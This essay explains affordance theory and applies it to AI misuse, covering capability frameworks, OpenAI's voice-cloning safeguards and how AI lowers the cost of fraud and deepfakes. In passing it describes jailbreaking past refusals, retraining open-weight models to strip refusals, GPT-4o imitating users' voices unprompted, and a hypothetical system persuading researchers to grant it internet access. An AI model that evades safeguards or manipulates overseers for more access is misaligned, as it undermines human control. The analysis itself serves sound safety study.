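# Affordances of AI systems: how what a system lets people do shapes its risks of misuse

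## What an affordance is

An affordance is a use that an object, a place or a technology makes possible, easy or hard for a particular person in particular circumstances. A staircase affords climbing to most adults but not to a crawling infant. A phone affords filming to anyone who knows it has a camera and can use it. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word in the 1960s for his research on how animals perceive their surroundings. Designers, sociologists and media scholars later adopted it to describe what people can do with tools, buildings and software.

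The concept of affordance helps to explain the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), which means the intentional use of an AI system to achieve a harmful outcome. Someone who copies a stranger's voice to defraud the stranger's parents misuses a voice generator. Someone who falls ill after trusting a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine is harmed by an error, not by misuse. Whether the fraud happens depends partly on the fraudster's intentions. It also depends on matters of affordance: whether the product accepts a recording of another person, how much skill the copying takes, and whether the fraudster knows that it is possible.

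### From psychology to design

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, Gibson defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". His first example was the ground. A surface that is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, wide enough and rigid enough will support an animal. A physicist could measure all four properties without mentioning an animal, but whether the surface is wide and rigid enough depends on the animal's size and weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. A firm surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. An affordance therefore depends on both the thing and its user, and cannot be identified from the thing's physical properties alone.

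Gibson's idea of affordances included injury from the beginning. A knife can cut its user as well as other things, depending on how it is handled, and a cliff edge affords falling as well as walking along it. Gibson also held that an affordance doesn't depend on what a person wants. The gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox invites posting only when a person has a letter to send. Gibson disagreed, saying that the postbox always affords posting to "a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system", and that the need to post a letter affects only how much attention people pay to it. His description includes a social institution, the postal service, among the things that make the use possible.

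Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word into design with *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988). He concluded that when people use an unfamiliar object, its appearance tells them much of what they need to know. Designers adopted the word from him and used it for the actions that a user can see are possible. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) conceded that he had meant "perceived affordance" all along and took the blame for the confusion. Real and perceived affordances can differ. Every computer screen within arm's reach affords touching, though only some screens respond. An icon shows users where to click but adds no real affordance, since they could click on that spot anyway. Locking the mouse button wherever a click would be pointless would change what they can actually do.

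The same difference matters for AI products. If a company removes a button from a menu, fewer users will notice what the button let them do. But users can still do it if a typed request produces the same picture.

*Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) sorts cases by whether an affordance exists and whether anything perceptible points to it. A *perceptible* affordance meets both conditions, like a flat plate on a door that affords pushing and looks as if it does. A *hidden* affordance exists but nothing reveals it, like the fall afforded by a pit covered with brush. A *false* affordance appears to exist but does not, as when a vertical handle suggests that a locked door can be pulled open. Chatbots have all three. Typing in the text box is a perceptible affordance. The ability to imitate a particular colleague's e-mail style may be hidden, because no menu lists it. If a chatbot has no clock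 or calendar but confirms that it will send a reminder tomorrow, the reminder is a false affordance.

Gaver also described *sequential* affordances, where acting on one reveals the next. Someone who grasps a door handle feels that it turns, and once it has turned, they naturally pull. Someone who uploads a photograph to an image editor may find an option to change the clothes or the background, and so discover a use they hadn't planned.

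Gibson's broad sense is the better starting point for thinking about misuse. In *Rethinking Affordance*, the introduction to a special issue of *Media Theory*, Scarlett and Zeilinger argue that Norman's version narrows the idea to uses that a designer has planned and built in. Plenty of harmful uses are ones nobody planned or advertised. Restating Gibson in the undated essay *Affordances and Design*, Norman wrote: "Some affordances are yet to be discovered. Some are dangerous." What users perceive still matters a great deal, because it affects how many of them will find a dangerous use.

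### Features, affordances and outcomes

An *affordance* is something a product lets a person do. People often confuse it with a *feature*, which is a concrete part of the product, or an *outcome*, which is something that happened because of it. A kitchen knife's sharp edge is a feature, cutting is an affordance, and a sliced loaf or a wounded hand is an outcome. The edge is either there or not, and the loaf is either sliced or not, but cutting comes in degrees. It is easy for a cook, awkward for someone with arthritis, and impossible for a toddler who can't reach the knife in a high cupboard.

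Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, use three tests from earlier work in communication research. An affordance must vary, must not be a feature, and must not be an outcome. An upload button in an image generator fails the second test because it is a feature. A fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs fails the third because it is an outcome. Making a convincing false picture of a real person lies between the feature and the outcome, and it passes all three tests, since it may be trivial on one product and laborious on another.

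*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) makes the same distinctions using a button on a website. The button is the feature, the suggestion that the user can click it is the affordance, and submitting a form may be the outcome. "Affordance" here again has Norman's perceived sense. That sense works well for the paper's subject, interfaces that trick people into acting against their own interests. It fits misuse less well, since a person intent on fraud will look for uses that no interface suggests.

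### A few terms from AI

An *AI model* is the program that results from training on large amounts of data. It consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output such as a paragraph, a picture or speech. An *AI system* is one or more models together with everything that makes them usable: the website or app, the standing instructions, the connections to other software, and the checks. ChatGPT is a system whose models change from one version to the next. A *prompt* is what the user gives the system to work on, usually text and often an image or recording.

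A *safety filter* is a separate model or rule that checks prompts or outputs and blocks those that break the provider's policy. An *open-weight model* has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter on their own machines. It runs there without a filter unless the person running it keeps one. The same model can be used in both a homework helper for schools and an app for faking photographs. These two systems let their users do very different things, so affordance is separate from capability, which is what a system is able to do.

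### Six mechanisms

Saying that a product "affords" something doesn't specify how strongly. The sociologist Jenny Davis began working on this gap after a student asked how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope around a property. Both keep people off the land, but the fence blocks their way, while the rope only signals that they should stay out. In February 2015, Davis proposed four grades on the website The Society Pages: request, demand, allow and encourage. Davis's 2016 paper with James Chouinard added discourage and refuse, and called all six the *mechanisms* of affordance. The verbs are figurative because, as Davis and Chouinard point out, even the firmest demand or refusal comes from human designers and coders.

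A design *requests* an action when it steers people towards it but leaves other options open. Speed bumps request slow driving, and Facebook requested a profile picture but let members decline. Many chatbots request feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, which users can ignore without losing anything. A design *demands* an action when people can't use it without taking that action. At the time of the paper, people had to tick a gender box to register on Facebook. An image generator makes two demands if users must sign in and type a prompt before it produces anything.

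Three of the other mechanisms describe how a design responds to something the user already wants to do. A design *encourages* an action by making it easier or more attractive than the alternatives. "Like" and "Share" buttons, for example, encourage people to react to other people's posts. In an image generator, a row of ready-made styles next to the upload button encourages people to restyle photographs, including photographs of someone else.

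A system *discourages* an action by leaving it available but putting a barrier in the way. Ibrahim and colleagues give an example from a study of ChatGPT users' privacy concerns. To keep their conversations from being used to train future models, users had to either give up their chat history or find a request procedure buried in an FAQ page. None of the study's participants found the procedure.

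A technology *refuses* an action when that action seems impossible. Some cars will not lock their doors while the engine is running, the key is in the ignition and the car is in park, whatever button the driver presses. An image generator refuses when its safety filter blocks a request for a nude picture of a named person and the user gets a notice instead.

*Allow* covers every use that a design neither promotes nor hinders. A social network allows its members to post good news or bad. A chatbot's text box allows a user to request a letter of condolence or, just as easily unless a filter blocks it, a letter asking for money under a false name. Much misuse starts with uses that a product merely allows.

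The grades have no sharp boundaries, and a single feature may belong to several at once. An online form with red stars beside some of its questions requests answers to all of them, demands answers to the starred ones, and refuses to go on without those. The grade also depends on the person. Davis and Chouinard describe a car that will not start without its key, and a thief who starts it by rearranging the wires. For the thief, the refusal is only discouragement. Likewise, a safety filter refuses a user who gives up at the first notice, but only discourages one who knows that a different wording will get through. A provider's statement that its system "refuses" some request is therefore incomplete unless the provider also says which users the system stops.

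### Three conditions

In a comment on Davis's 2015 post, Nathan Jurgenson asked for whom a request is a request and not a demand. The later paper answers with three *conditions* that determine how a mechanism works for a given person.

*Perception* is what the person knows about the thing. Google's e-mail service had long let people take back a message just after sending it, but the setting was several clicks deep, and neither Davis nor Chouinard knew about it. In their terms, the service allowed some users to unsend mail and refused the two of them. *Dexterity* is what the person can do, physically and mentally. A wheelchair user may understand what stairs are for and still be unable to climb them. *Cultural and institutional legitimacy* is the support or disapproval that surrounds the use. A driving licence changes what a car affords a person without changing the car. So can social attitudes,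 which led many American women born before the 1950s never to learn to drive, although they were legally free to.

An open-weight image model illustrates the roles of perception, dexterity and legitimacy. Most people don't perceive what it would let them do, because they have never heard of it. Many of those who have heard of it lack the dexterity to install and run it, or a powerful enough computer. If someone puts the model on a website with one upload button and advertises it, both obstacles shrink, although the model is unchanged. Legitimacy is harder to assess, because people who misuse a tool often find approval in a small group even though wider society would disapprove. Davis and Chouinard note something similar in video games, where players use cheat codes because they know the workaround, have the skill to apply it, and belong to a community that treats cheating as normal.

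The framework has two weak points. First, Davis and Chouinard call each condition necessary, yet an unlicensed driver can still drive, and they themselves write that such a driver meets refusal "or at least" discouragement. Similarly, disapproval discourages misuse but seldom prevents it. Second, the framework conflicts with Gibson and Gaver, for whom a hidden affordance exists whether or not anyone knows of it. In the 2016 framework, an artefact refuses a use to anyone who doesn't know about it. Both descriptions can hold, but a developer who relies only on the second may mistake secrecy for safety, because a use that ordinary customers overlook stops being hidden once one of them posts instructions.

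### Between determinism and neutrality

The concept appeals to scholars largely because it avoids two extremes. One is technological determinism, the view that a technology fixes how people use it and what follows. Critics have accused the media theorist Marshall McLuhan of determinism, and also actor-network theory, Bruno Latour's school, which treats objects as actors alongside people. The other extreme is the view that technology is a neutral tool and everything depends on the user. Scarlett and Zeilinger report that scholars present affordance as a "third way" between determinism and social constructivism, the view that people's practices and interpretations make a technology what it is. Davis states the middle position in *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* (2023), writing that features "shape, but do not determine" what a technology does.

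When Twitter limited posts to 140 characters, some people got around the limit by stringing posts together into one long narrative. The limit made it easiest to be brief, but people who cared enough could still write at length. This suggests a testable prediction about misuse. Making a harmful use harder should deter people who would have done it on a whim, but it should do much less to deter people with a strong motive and some skill.

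### Is the word too loose to be useful?

People began complaining about the word soon after it became popular. Norman wrote his 1999 essay after losing patience with an online discussion in which designers kept saying they had put an affordance somewhere. In *Signifiers, not affordances*, a 2008 column for the magazine *Interactions*, he told designers to forget affordances and use the term *signifier* instead, for any perceivable cue to what a person can do. The education researcher Martin Oliver had gone further in 2005. He thought so little of Gibson's meaning survived that he doubted people should use the word at all.

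Surveys of the literature partly support the critics. *Explicating Affordances* (Evans et al., 2017) reviewed 82 scholarly works on communication technology. Much of the research described a particular affordance without engaging with other scholarship on it, and several studies listed affordances with little conceptual work to support them. *'Affordance'* (Harwood and Hafezieh, 2017) found that the term was used with divergent meanings. *The Case for Design Affordances* (Koutamanis, 2026) still describes a "disparate body of knowledge and opinion" in design studies.

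Davis accepts much of this. In a 2021 interview with Laddapong, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, she agreed that a concept can become blurred and overused as it moves between disciplines. But she still considers the word essential because it lets researchers describe technology's real effects without treating them as inevitable. She and Chouinard saw no need for another definition, but they asked researchers to state which one they are using and to say how a technology affords something, for whom and in what circumstances.

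This answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of subjectivity. Another reader of the 2015 post asked whether there is an objective standard for deciding an affordance's grade. The 2016 paper describes its categories as reference points on a continuum and gives no way to settle a disagreement between two observers. The authors acknowledge that one person may see a firm request where another sees a demand.

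Claims about how an app could be misused should be specific enough to test. Nobody could check the claim "This app affords deception." A tester could use the app to check the claim "This app lets a person with no audio training produce a recording in a named individual's voice, without that individual's consent," because it specifies a user, a use and a circumstance.

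## Capability and affordance in AI systems

If a tester tries to make an app imitate someone's voice and fails, the model behind the app may lack that capability. Or the model may imitate voices very well, but the app doesn't afford that use because it has nowhere to upload a sample of the person's speech. The difference matters for misuse because a company can add an upload button much faster than it can train a model.

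The word "affordance" has two senses in writing about AI, which makes affordances harder to distinguish from capabilities. Design researchers use it to mean what a system offers its users, while AI safety researchers often use it to mean what a system's environment offers the system, such as a web browser or a machine to run code on.

*Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) treats an affordance as a relation φ(*a*, *o*, *e*), which holds when an entity *o* affords some action to an actor *a* in an environment *e*. The actor need not be human, so the notation fits both the design sense and the safety sense of the term. It expresses the design sense when *a* is a fraudster and *o* is a chatbot, and the safety sense when *a* is the chatbot and *o* is a mail server.

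### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* in November 2023. In it, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues define the affordances available to a system as its "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world". These include internet access, plugins and the number of people the system interacts with. By a *system* they mean a model together with its standing instructions and any database from which it retrieves text. They wrote for auditors worried about catastrophes, but their definitions also apply to smaller harms.

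A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. For a system that has learned to browse the web, browsing is an absolute capability, but it is a contextual one only when the system has an internet connection. A system's *reachable capabilities* are its contextual ones plus whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. Sharkey and colleagues (2023) gave the example of GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but, if it could browse the web, could find a calculator and add them there.

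In symbols, let *C*(*s*, *A*) be the set of useful things that system *s* could do with a set of affordances *A*. Let *A* be what the system has now, and *A*⁺ the same set enlarged by everything the system could go on to obtain. Then:

- contextual capability = *C*(*s*, *A*)
- reachable capability = *C*(*s*, *A*⁺)
- absolute capability = the union of *C*(*s*, *X*) over every possible set *X*

Every contextual capability is reachable, and every reachable capability is absolute. The definition of absolute capability doesn't include the present set of affordances, *A*, so Sharkey and colleagues can say that a system with more affordances has greater contextual and reachable capabilities while its absolute capabilities stay constant. This claim follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it.

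While a model trains on a fixed collection of text, its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, but its contextual capabilities barely change because all it can do is output predictions for the batch of data it is given. A company can make a product riskier by improving the model or by connecting an unchanged model to more systems, so reviewers who look only at new models will miss the risks from new connections.

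Whether a system's absolute capabilities stay constant also depends on what counts as part of the system. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no skill at cyberattacks may acquire some if its standing instructions include the documentation for hacking software. Those instructions are part of the system, so its absolute capabilities have grown, whereas reading the same documentation on the web would expand only its affordances. Plugins make this distinction harder to draw because they often come with instructions that teach the model how to use them. Anyone who says that a new tool did not change a system's absolute capabilities should also say whether the system's instructions changed.

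Absolute capability is also hard to determine because a hypothetical set of affordances has no limit. A weak model can add if it has a calculator, and can answer questions about chemistry if it can consult a willing chemist. Under a literal reading of the definition, almost any system is capable of almost anything. The term is useful only when the model itself supplies most of the skill, and evaluators have to judge how much help is too much. Contextual capability is easier to determine because an evaluator can list the tools a product has.

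Reviewing an AI system's tools one at a time isn't enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) examines diagrams in which an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to make the second available. Such diagrams cannot represent two capabilities that produce a new one only in combination. For example, connecting a model that speaks in a chosen voice to a phone line lets the system call a stranger and hold a conversation, which neither could do alone. If one team reviews the voice model and another reviews the phone line, both may approve without anyone having considered such calls.

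### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*Propensity* is a system's tendency to show one behaviour rather than another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which usually politely refused requests for harmful or discriminatory text. The model could still write such text, as users showed by *jailbreaking* it, which means wording a prompt to get around the refusals.

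Capability and propensity require different evidence. A single harmful output, in any setting, proves that a system can produce it. Evaluators can establish a propensity only by observing the system across a representative range of settings, and that range is enormous.

A low test score can also mislead. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a large set of audio tasks. It got almost nothing right on some that other models handled well. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had apologized and declined to do tasks such as classifying the musical genre of recordings. Anyone who saw only the scores would have mistaken refusal for inability, and might have concluded that the model was harmless in areas where it had only declined to answer.

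### An email tool from both sides

Email shows how the two senses of affordance connect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), another Apollo Research report, describes a system that is capable of using email but cannot do so until somebody gives it access to the infrastructure for sending and receiving mail. The email tool is an affordance available to the system, and it turns an absolute capability into a contextual one.

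For the user, the same tool is an affordance in the design sense. A charity's secretary can have the system write and send forty personal thank-you letters, and a fraudster can use it the same way to send forty personal pleas for money. The user acts through the system, which acts through the mail server, so what the user can do depends partly on what the system can access.

What people can do with an AI system depends only partly on the tools the system is connected to, because users have tools of their own. A fraudster can copy a letter out of a chatbot that has no email access and send it by hand. Removing a chatbot's email tool makes the fraud slower but leaves the letter just as persuasive. A system can also have affordances that its users lack. For example, a shop might connect its chatbot to email so that it can confirm refunds, but give customers no way to use it to send mail to anybody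 else.

Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from *permissions*, which are what developers authorise a system to do with its access. For example, a system that can open a social media site and read posts still needs permission to publish its own, and that permission is useless without access to the site. A developer might also let a system draft emails but not send them, or let it send them only to colleagues. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether a task needs a given affordance, considering every action it would make possible, and using permissions to narrow it if it must be kept.

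That advice is about people losing control of an AI system, but it also helps prevent deliberate misuse. How much it helps depends largely on how the developer enforces the permission. If the mail software rejects outside addresses, no prompt can get a message to a stranger, but a cleverly worded prompt may be enough if the only barrier is a sentence in the model's instructions.

### Singapore's different dividing line

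*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) distinguishes capability from affordance differently. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. The paper's Agentic Risk and Capability framework is for organisations that run AI *agents*, systems that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The framework defines a capability as an action an agent can perform on its own with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or searching the internet. Affordances are the agent's components (its language model, instructions, tools and memory) and its design, which includes access controls and monitoring.

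The language model itself therefore counts as an affordance, whereas Sharkey and colleagues treat it as the core of the system. The Singapore definition of a capability is close to their definition of a contextual capability. If an organisation disconnects its agent's email tool, the agent loses the capability to send mail under the Singapore definition. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definitions, it loses the contextual capability but keeps the absolute one.

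Khoo and colleagues want organisations to attach safety controls to actions rather than tools, because tools are too numerous and change too quickly. Several rival products let an agent search the web, and a rule for one would not cover the others. Conversely, a single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. Rules about actions also let an organisation scrutinise its riskier agents more closely, and people who have never heard of the software can understand them. One capability on the framework's list is *official communication*, in which an agent publishes statements on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. An agent might use an email tool for this, or only for something less risky, such as sending reminders to staff.

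How reassuring it is to hear that an AI system "doesn't have that capability" depends on how capability is defined. If a bank says its assistant lacks the capability to send official letters, in the Singapore sense this means only that the assistant has no means of sending them at present, and someone could connect it to one tomorrow. A developer who says the same about absolute capability is claiming that no connection would let the system do it. The weaker claim may be enough for the bank, as long as the bank decides what the assistant connects to. It isn't enough for a company that is about to let strangers download a model, because they will choose which tools to connect to it.

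### Voice Engine

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model the company built in late 2022. OpenAI trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would make for a given text. To produce new speech, the model needs the text and a 15-second sample of the speaker. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result closely matches how that speaker would say the words. It needs no further training for a particular person, so any 15-second sample is enough.

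The first products offered much less than that. In September 2023 OpenAI used Voice Engine for spoken conversation in ChatGPT, using the voices of professional actors. In November it released a text-to-speech service for developers with six preset voices. Actors had recorded a 15-second sample for each voice, so the presets relied on the same process that could imitate a stranger. But OpenAI chose the samples, so developers could have the model read out any text but could not add other voices.

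OpenAI began privately testing custom voices with a small group of partners in late 2023 and announced the test the following March in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). Doctors at a Rhode Island health system used OpenAI's model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the voice sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. A fraudster could take a sample from somebody's holiday video in the same way, and the model would perform the same task in both cases.

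OpenAI therefore relied on rules. Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit and informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices. Watermarks and monitoring helped OpenAI enforce these terms, but the terms did not change the model's ability to imitate a speaker who had never agreed. OpenAI decided not to release custom voices widely at that point.

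By then OpenAI had a general-purpose model with a similar ability, GPT-4o, which takes in speech and produces it directly. In rare cases during testing, it imitated the user's voice without being asked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, the company restricted this ability in two ways. During training, it used the preset voices as examples of ideal answers, which changed the model's propensity to imitate other voices. It also built a separate classifier that compares the speech with the chosen preset voice while the model is talking, and blocks the output if they don't match. In Apollo's terms, that classifier is a guardrail, a limit on the affordances available to the system.

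In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice (a recall of 1.0). About one in 25 of its blocks in English, and one in 20 in other languages, wrongly interrupted speech that was in the right voice (a precision of 0.96 and 0.95). Despite the training, OpenAI still listed unintentional imitation as a weakness of the model and relied on the classifier to end the conversation when it happened.

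Access to custom voices has widened slowly since then. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" for organisations that want a distinctive voice. Newer speech models now imitated the voices. OpenAI still limited the service to eligible customers, who had to apply through its sales staff, and gave safety as the reason. ChatGPT itself kept to preset voices when OpenAI replaced its voice model in July 2026, and *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) described safeguards against imitating a real person.

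On 16 October 2026, OpenAI gave every customer of its API a way to create new voices (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). An API is the interface through which developers connect their software to a model. The customer types a description, such as a calm adult voice with an American accent and a slightly raspy texture, and the service generates a matching voice. OpenAI's developer guide forbids requests for children's voices or imitations of named people, but this method requires no recording and no proof of consent.

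Copying a voice from a recording remained much harder in late October. OpenAI offered it only to eligible customers, who had to upload two recordings of the same speaker. One was a sample of up to 60 seconds. In the other, the speaker read a fixed sentence consenting to the use of their voice, and the upload failed if they departed from the script. A fraudster who had a stranger's podcast, but no recording of the stranger reading that sentence, could not use OpenAI's tool to clone the voice. Someone with another cloning tool might try to fake the sentence, but they would have little need for OpenAI's tool.

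This is close to one of the safeguards OpenAI called for in March 2024, a check that the original speaker is knowingly taking part. OpenAI also called for a list of barred voices, to stop customers from creating voices too similar to those of prominent figures, but the developers' guide doesn't mention one. Almost four years after OpenAI built Voice Engine, an ordinary customer still couldn't use an OpenAI product to clone a stranger's voice from 15 seconds of speech.

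Other affordances grew faster. OpenAI released its conversational voice model GPT-Live-1 through the API on 10 September 2026 and opened outbound phone calls through the model to all organisations on 2 November. An API customer could then write a description of a voice and have a system using that voice ring a phone number, although the model needed no new absolute capability for this.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) contains two safety findings that depend on such distinctions. The company's *red teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested the model without the product's safeguards and found that it followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default. This finding is about propensity, since the model is capable of speaking in a real person's voice. OpenAI lets approved customers use voices from recordings with it.

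OpenAI also found that the cybersecurity risk from the GPT-Live models themselves was "highly constrained at launch" because they couldn't run code and had no broad access to tools, except by handing tasks to other models. This argument depends on the affordances available to the system, so it holds only as long as the tools stay the same. OpenAI acknowledged this by committing to reassess the safeguards before enabling more tools.

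### Hard cases

A model that refuses a harmful request it could carry out still has the capability. Carrying out the request is even among the model's contextual capabilities, because a differently worded prompt would get the result today. The refusal reflects the model's propensity. In the scheme of Sharkey and colleagues, a separate safety filter that blocks the output reduces the system's affordances and leaves the model's propensity unchanged.

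An ordinary user may see the same apology whether the model was trained to refuse the request or a filter blocked the finished picture. A user who persists may get past the training by rewording the request. The filter examines the picture however the request was worded, so getting past it requires producing a different picture or finding a copy of the model without the filter.

A system's capabilities include harmful uses that nobody has discovered. Sharkey and colleagues stress that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. Users may also add something the testers never tried, such as a program that works through a task in steps by passing one model's output to another. Studying a model's internal workings might one day let evaluators rule out a capability, but in 2023 the Apollo researchers considered the available methods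 inadequate for that.

A developer who reports finding no dangerous use should say who looked, for how long and with what tools, because finding none in an afternoon of typing prompts is weak evidence that none exists.

Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a trained chatbot in storage that nobody has loaded onto a computer. It has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual or reachable capability. That seems right for the system, but it leaves out the people around it. The stored file affords an engineer with the password a working chatbot within minutes, while it affords the public nothing. What it affords a thief with a copy depends on the thief's skill and computers.

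The case shows a gap in the idea of reachable capability, which covers only affordances that the system itself could make available. That definition suits concerns about systems acting on their own, such as Sharkey and colleagues' hypothetical system that has a single terminal for talking to researchers and persuades them to give it internet access. In misuse, a person usually adds what the system lacks, for instance by pasting in a list of phone numbers. An assessment of misuse therefore has to include what users, employees and thieves could supply.

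The last case is an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and trained further so that it no longer refuses requests. If the training does nothing else, the model's absolute capabilities stay the same, but its propensity changes, so it readily produces what it could already have produced. Further training can also add abilities. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that drastically improved a language model's performance using between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the computing used in its original training. Only tests of the altered model can show whether it has gained abilities.

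Removing a model's refusals changes what people can do with it more than it changes the model itself. Doing this takes some skill, but using the modified model takes much less. Whoever modified it can give copies to people who could not have modified it themselves, and those people can then use it in ways the original refused. The refusal rates that the developer measured before release do not apply to those copies.

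## How a range of uses becomes a range of harms

Much of the concern about affordances and misuse comes down to whether making a harmful act easier leads to more harm. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. A harmful act usually takes several steps.
2. An AI system can make some of those steps cheaper in money, skill, time or risk of getting caught.
3. Some people will act at the lower cost who would not have acted at the higher one.

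If all three are true, a system's affordances help determine how much harm people do and which people do it. Other factors include the law, the victims' defences and how many people want to cause harm.

### Steps and bottlenecks

Suppose a pupil wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake nude photograph. The pupil has to find a picture of the classmate, turn it into a convincing nude and send it round the school. Finding and sending pictures was already easy, so editing was the hard part. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that Photoshop took time and experience, and that the AI image generators available before 2022 were hard to use or gave inconsistent results. An app that does the editing removes the pupil's main obstacle.

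A chatbot can write a persuasive letter for a fraudster, but the fraudster also needs a bank account that can receive the money without leading the police to its owner. If getting such an account is the main obstacle, making letters easier to write will add little fraud.

The effect of an AI system depends on which steps toward harm it makes easier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, dividing each into steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The results suggest that AI helps more with three tactics (getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage) than with the other eleven. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues similarly that evidence for one step on a path to a much larger disaster is not evidence for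 the whole path.

### Do more people act when it costs less?

The premise about people's behaviour is the hardest to establish, but experiments can test parts of it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results. They earned one US cent per point reported, so claiming ten sixes paid 60 cents, while honest reports paid about 35 cents on average.

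Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 per cent of them were honest. Others had to instruct a machine to report for them, and their honesty depended heavily on the interface:

- When they had to write a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 6", about 75 per cent were honest.
- When they chose example data to train the machine, about half were.
- When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

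A second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did.

The design of the interface changed how many people cheated, even though none of these interfaces gave people a skill they lacked, since anybody can report a six. Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to how morally uncomfortable each one made cheating. The dial let people profit from a lie without having to state it. Some participants may also have taken a setting labelled "maximize profit" as permission to use it.

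The experiment is limited evidence about serious misuse because the stakes were a few cents and there was no obvious victim. Chatbots may also have less effect than the dial did. When participants in a later study wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter said they had requested any cheating, and they requested no more of it from machines than from people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* even reports that delegation improved behaviour in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

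The same later study points to another obstacle for wrongdoers, the need for willing helpers. About half of the people instructed to fully cheat reported honestly instead, even though they were paid to comply. The language models in the study, all now old, overwhelmingly did as instructed. A wrongdoer who once needed an accomplice had to ask people who might refuse or go to the police.

Kamachee and colleagues cite research on online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Determined people could still find the pirated copies, but enough others gave up to affect sales. Kamachee and colleagues expect small obstacles to deter people from making fake sexual images too, because many of those who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. But people who can't make a fake nude may keep looking, because they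 have no lawful substitute, such as buying a film they can't find for free. The piracy figures show that small obstacles can change behaviour, but they can't be used to predict how many people would stop making fake sexual images.

### Six ways to make harm easier

AI systems can make harmful acts easier in at least six ways, and a product may do some of these without doing the others.

The most familiar way AI systems enable harm is by replacing *skill*. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues held day-long workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. One harassment specialist recalled that faking a photograph used to take Photoshop, expertise and time. A scams specialist imagined someone who had never committed fraud thinking, "But, oh,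 it's so easy... Why don't I just do it?" These are expert opinions, and Kelley and colleagues did not measure how many people reason that way. But many of the tools are free or cheap and require no technical knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

*Speed* matters even to people who already have the skill. Someone angry with a former partner may calm down during an evening of photo editing, but not in the two minutes an app takes. Speed also leaves less time for a friend, a parent or a moderator to step in.

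*Volume* is the number of attempts one person can make. A romance scammer used to write to a few people at a time, often for weeks. Kelley and colleagues describe how one person can now use a dashboard to oversee chatbots that write to many more. Higher volume also strains the people who respond to abuse. One child-safety specialist in the workshops said that reports sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year while resources stagnated. But harm doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of messages, because recipients and spam filters learn to recognise repeated approaches.

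*Personalisation* fits an attack to a particular victim. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, teaches an image model what someone looks like from three to five photographs. Early misuse of the new image models mostly targeted celebrities, but as Kamachee and colleagues explain, such techniques made it possible to target almost anyone using a few social media or yearbook pictures. This changes who gets hurt as well as how often. A celebrity can expect a platform to respond quickly to a complaint, but a teacher or a schoolchild may wait much longer.

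*Concealment* can mean hiding who made something or hiding that it is fake. Many tools allow anonymous use, which protects their users from punishment. Realistic output makes fakes harder to detect. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80 per cent of the time. Newly generated images of child sexual abuse can also evade older defences, because platforms find known images by comparing digital fingerprints and a new image has no fingerprint on file.

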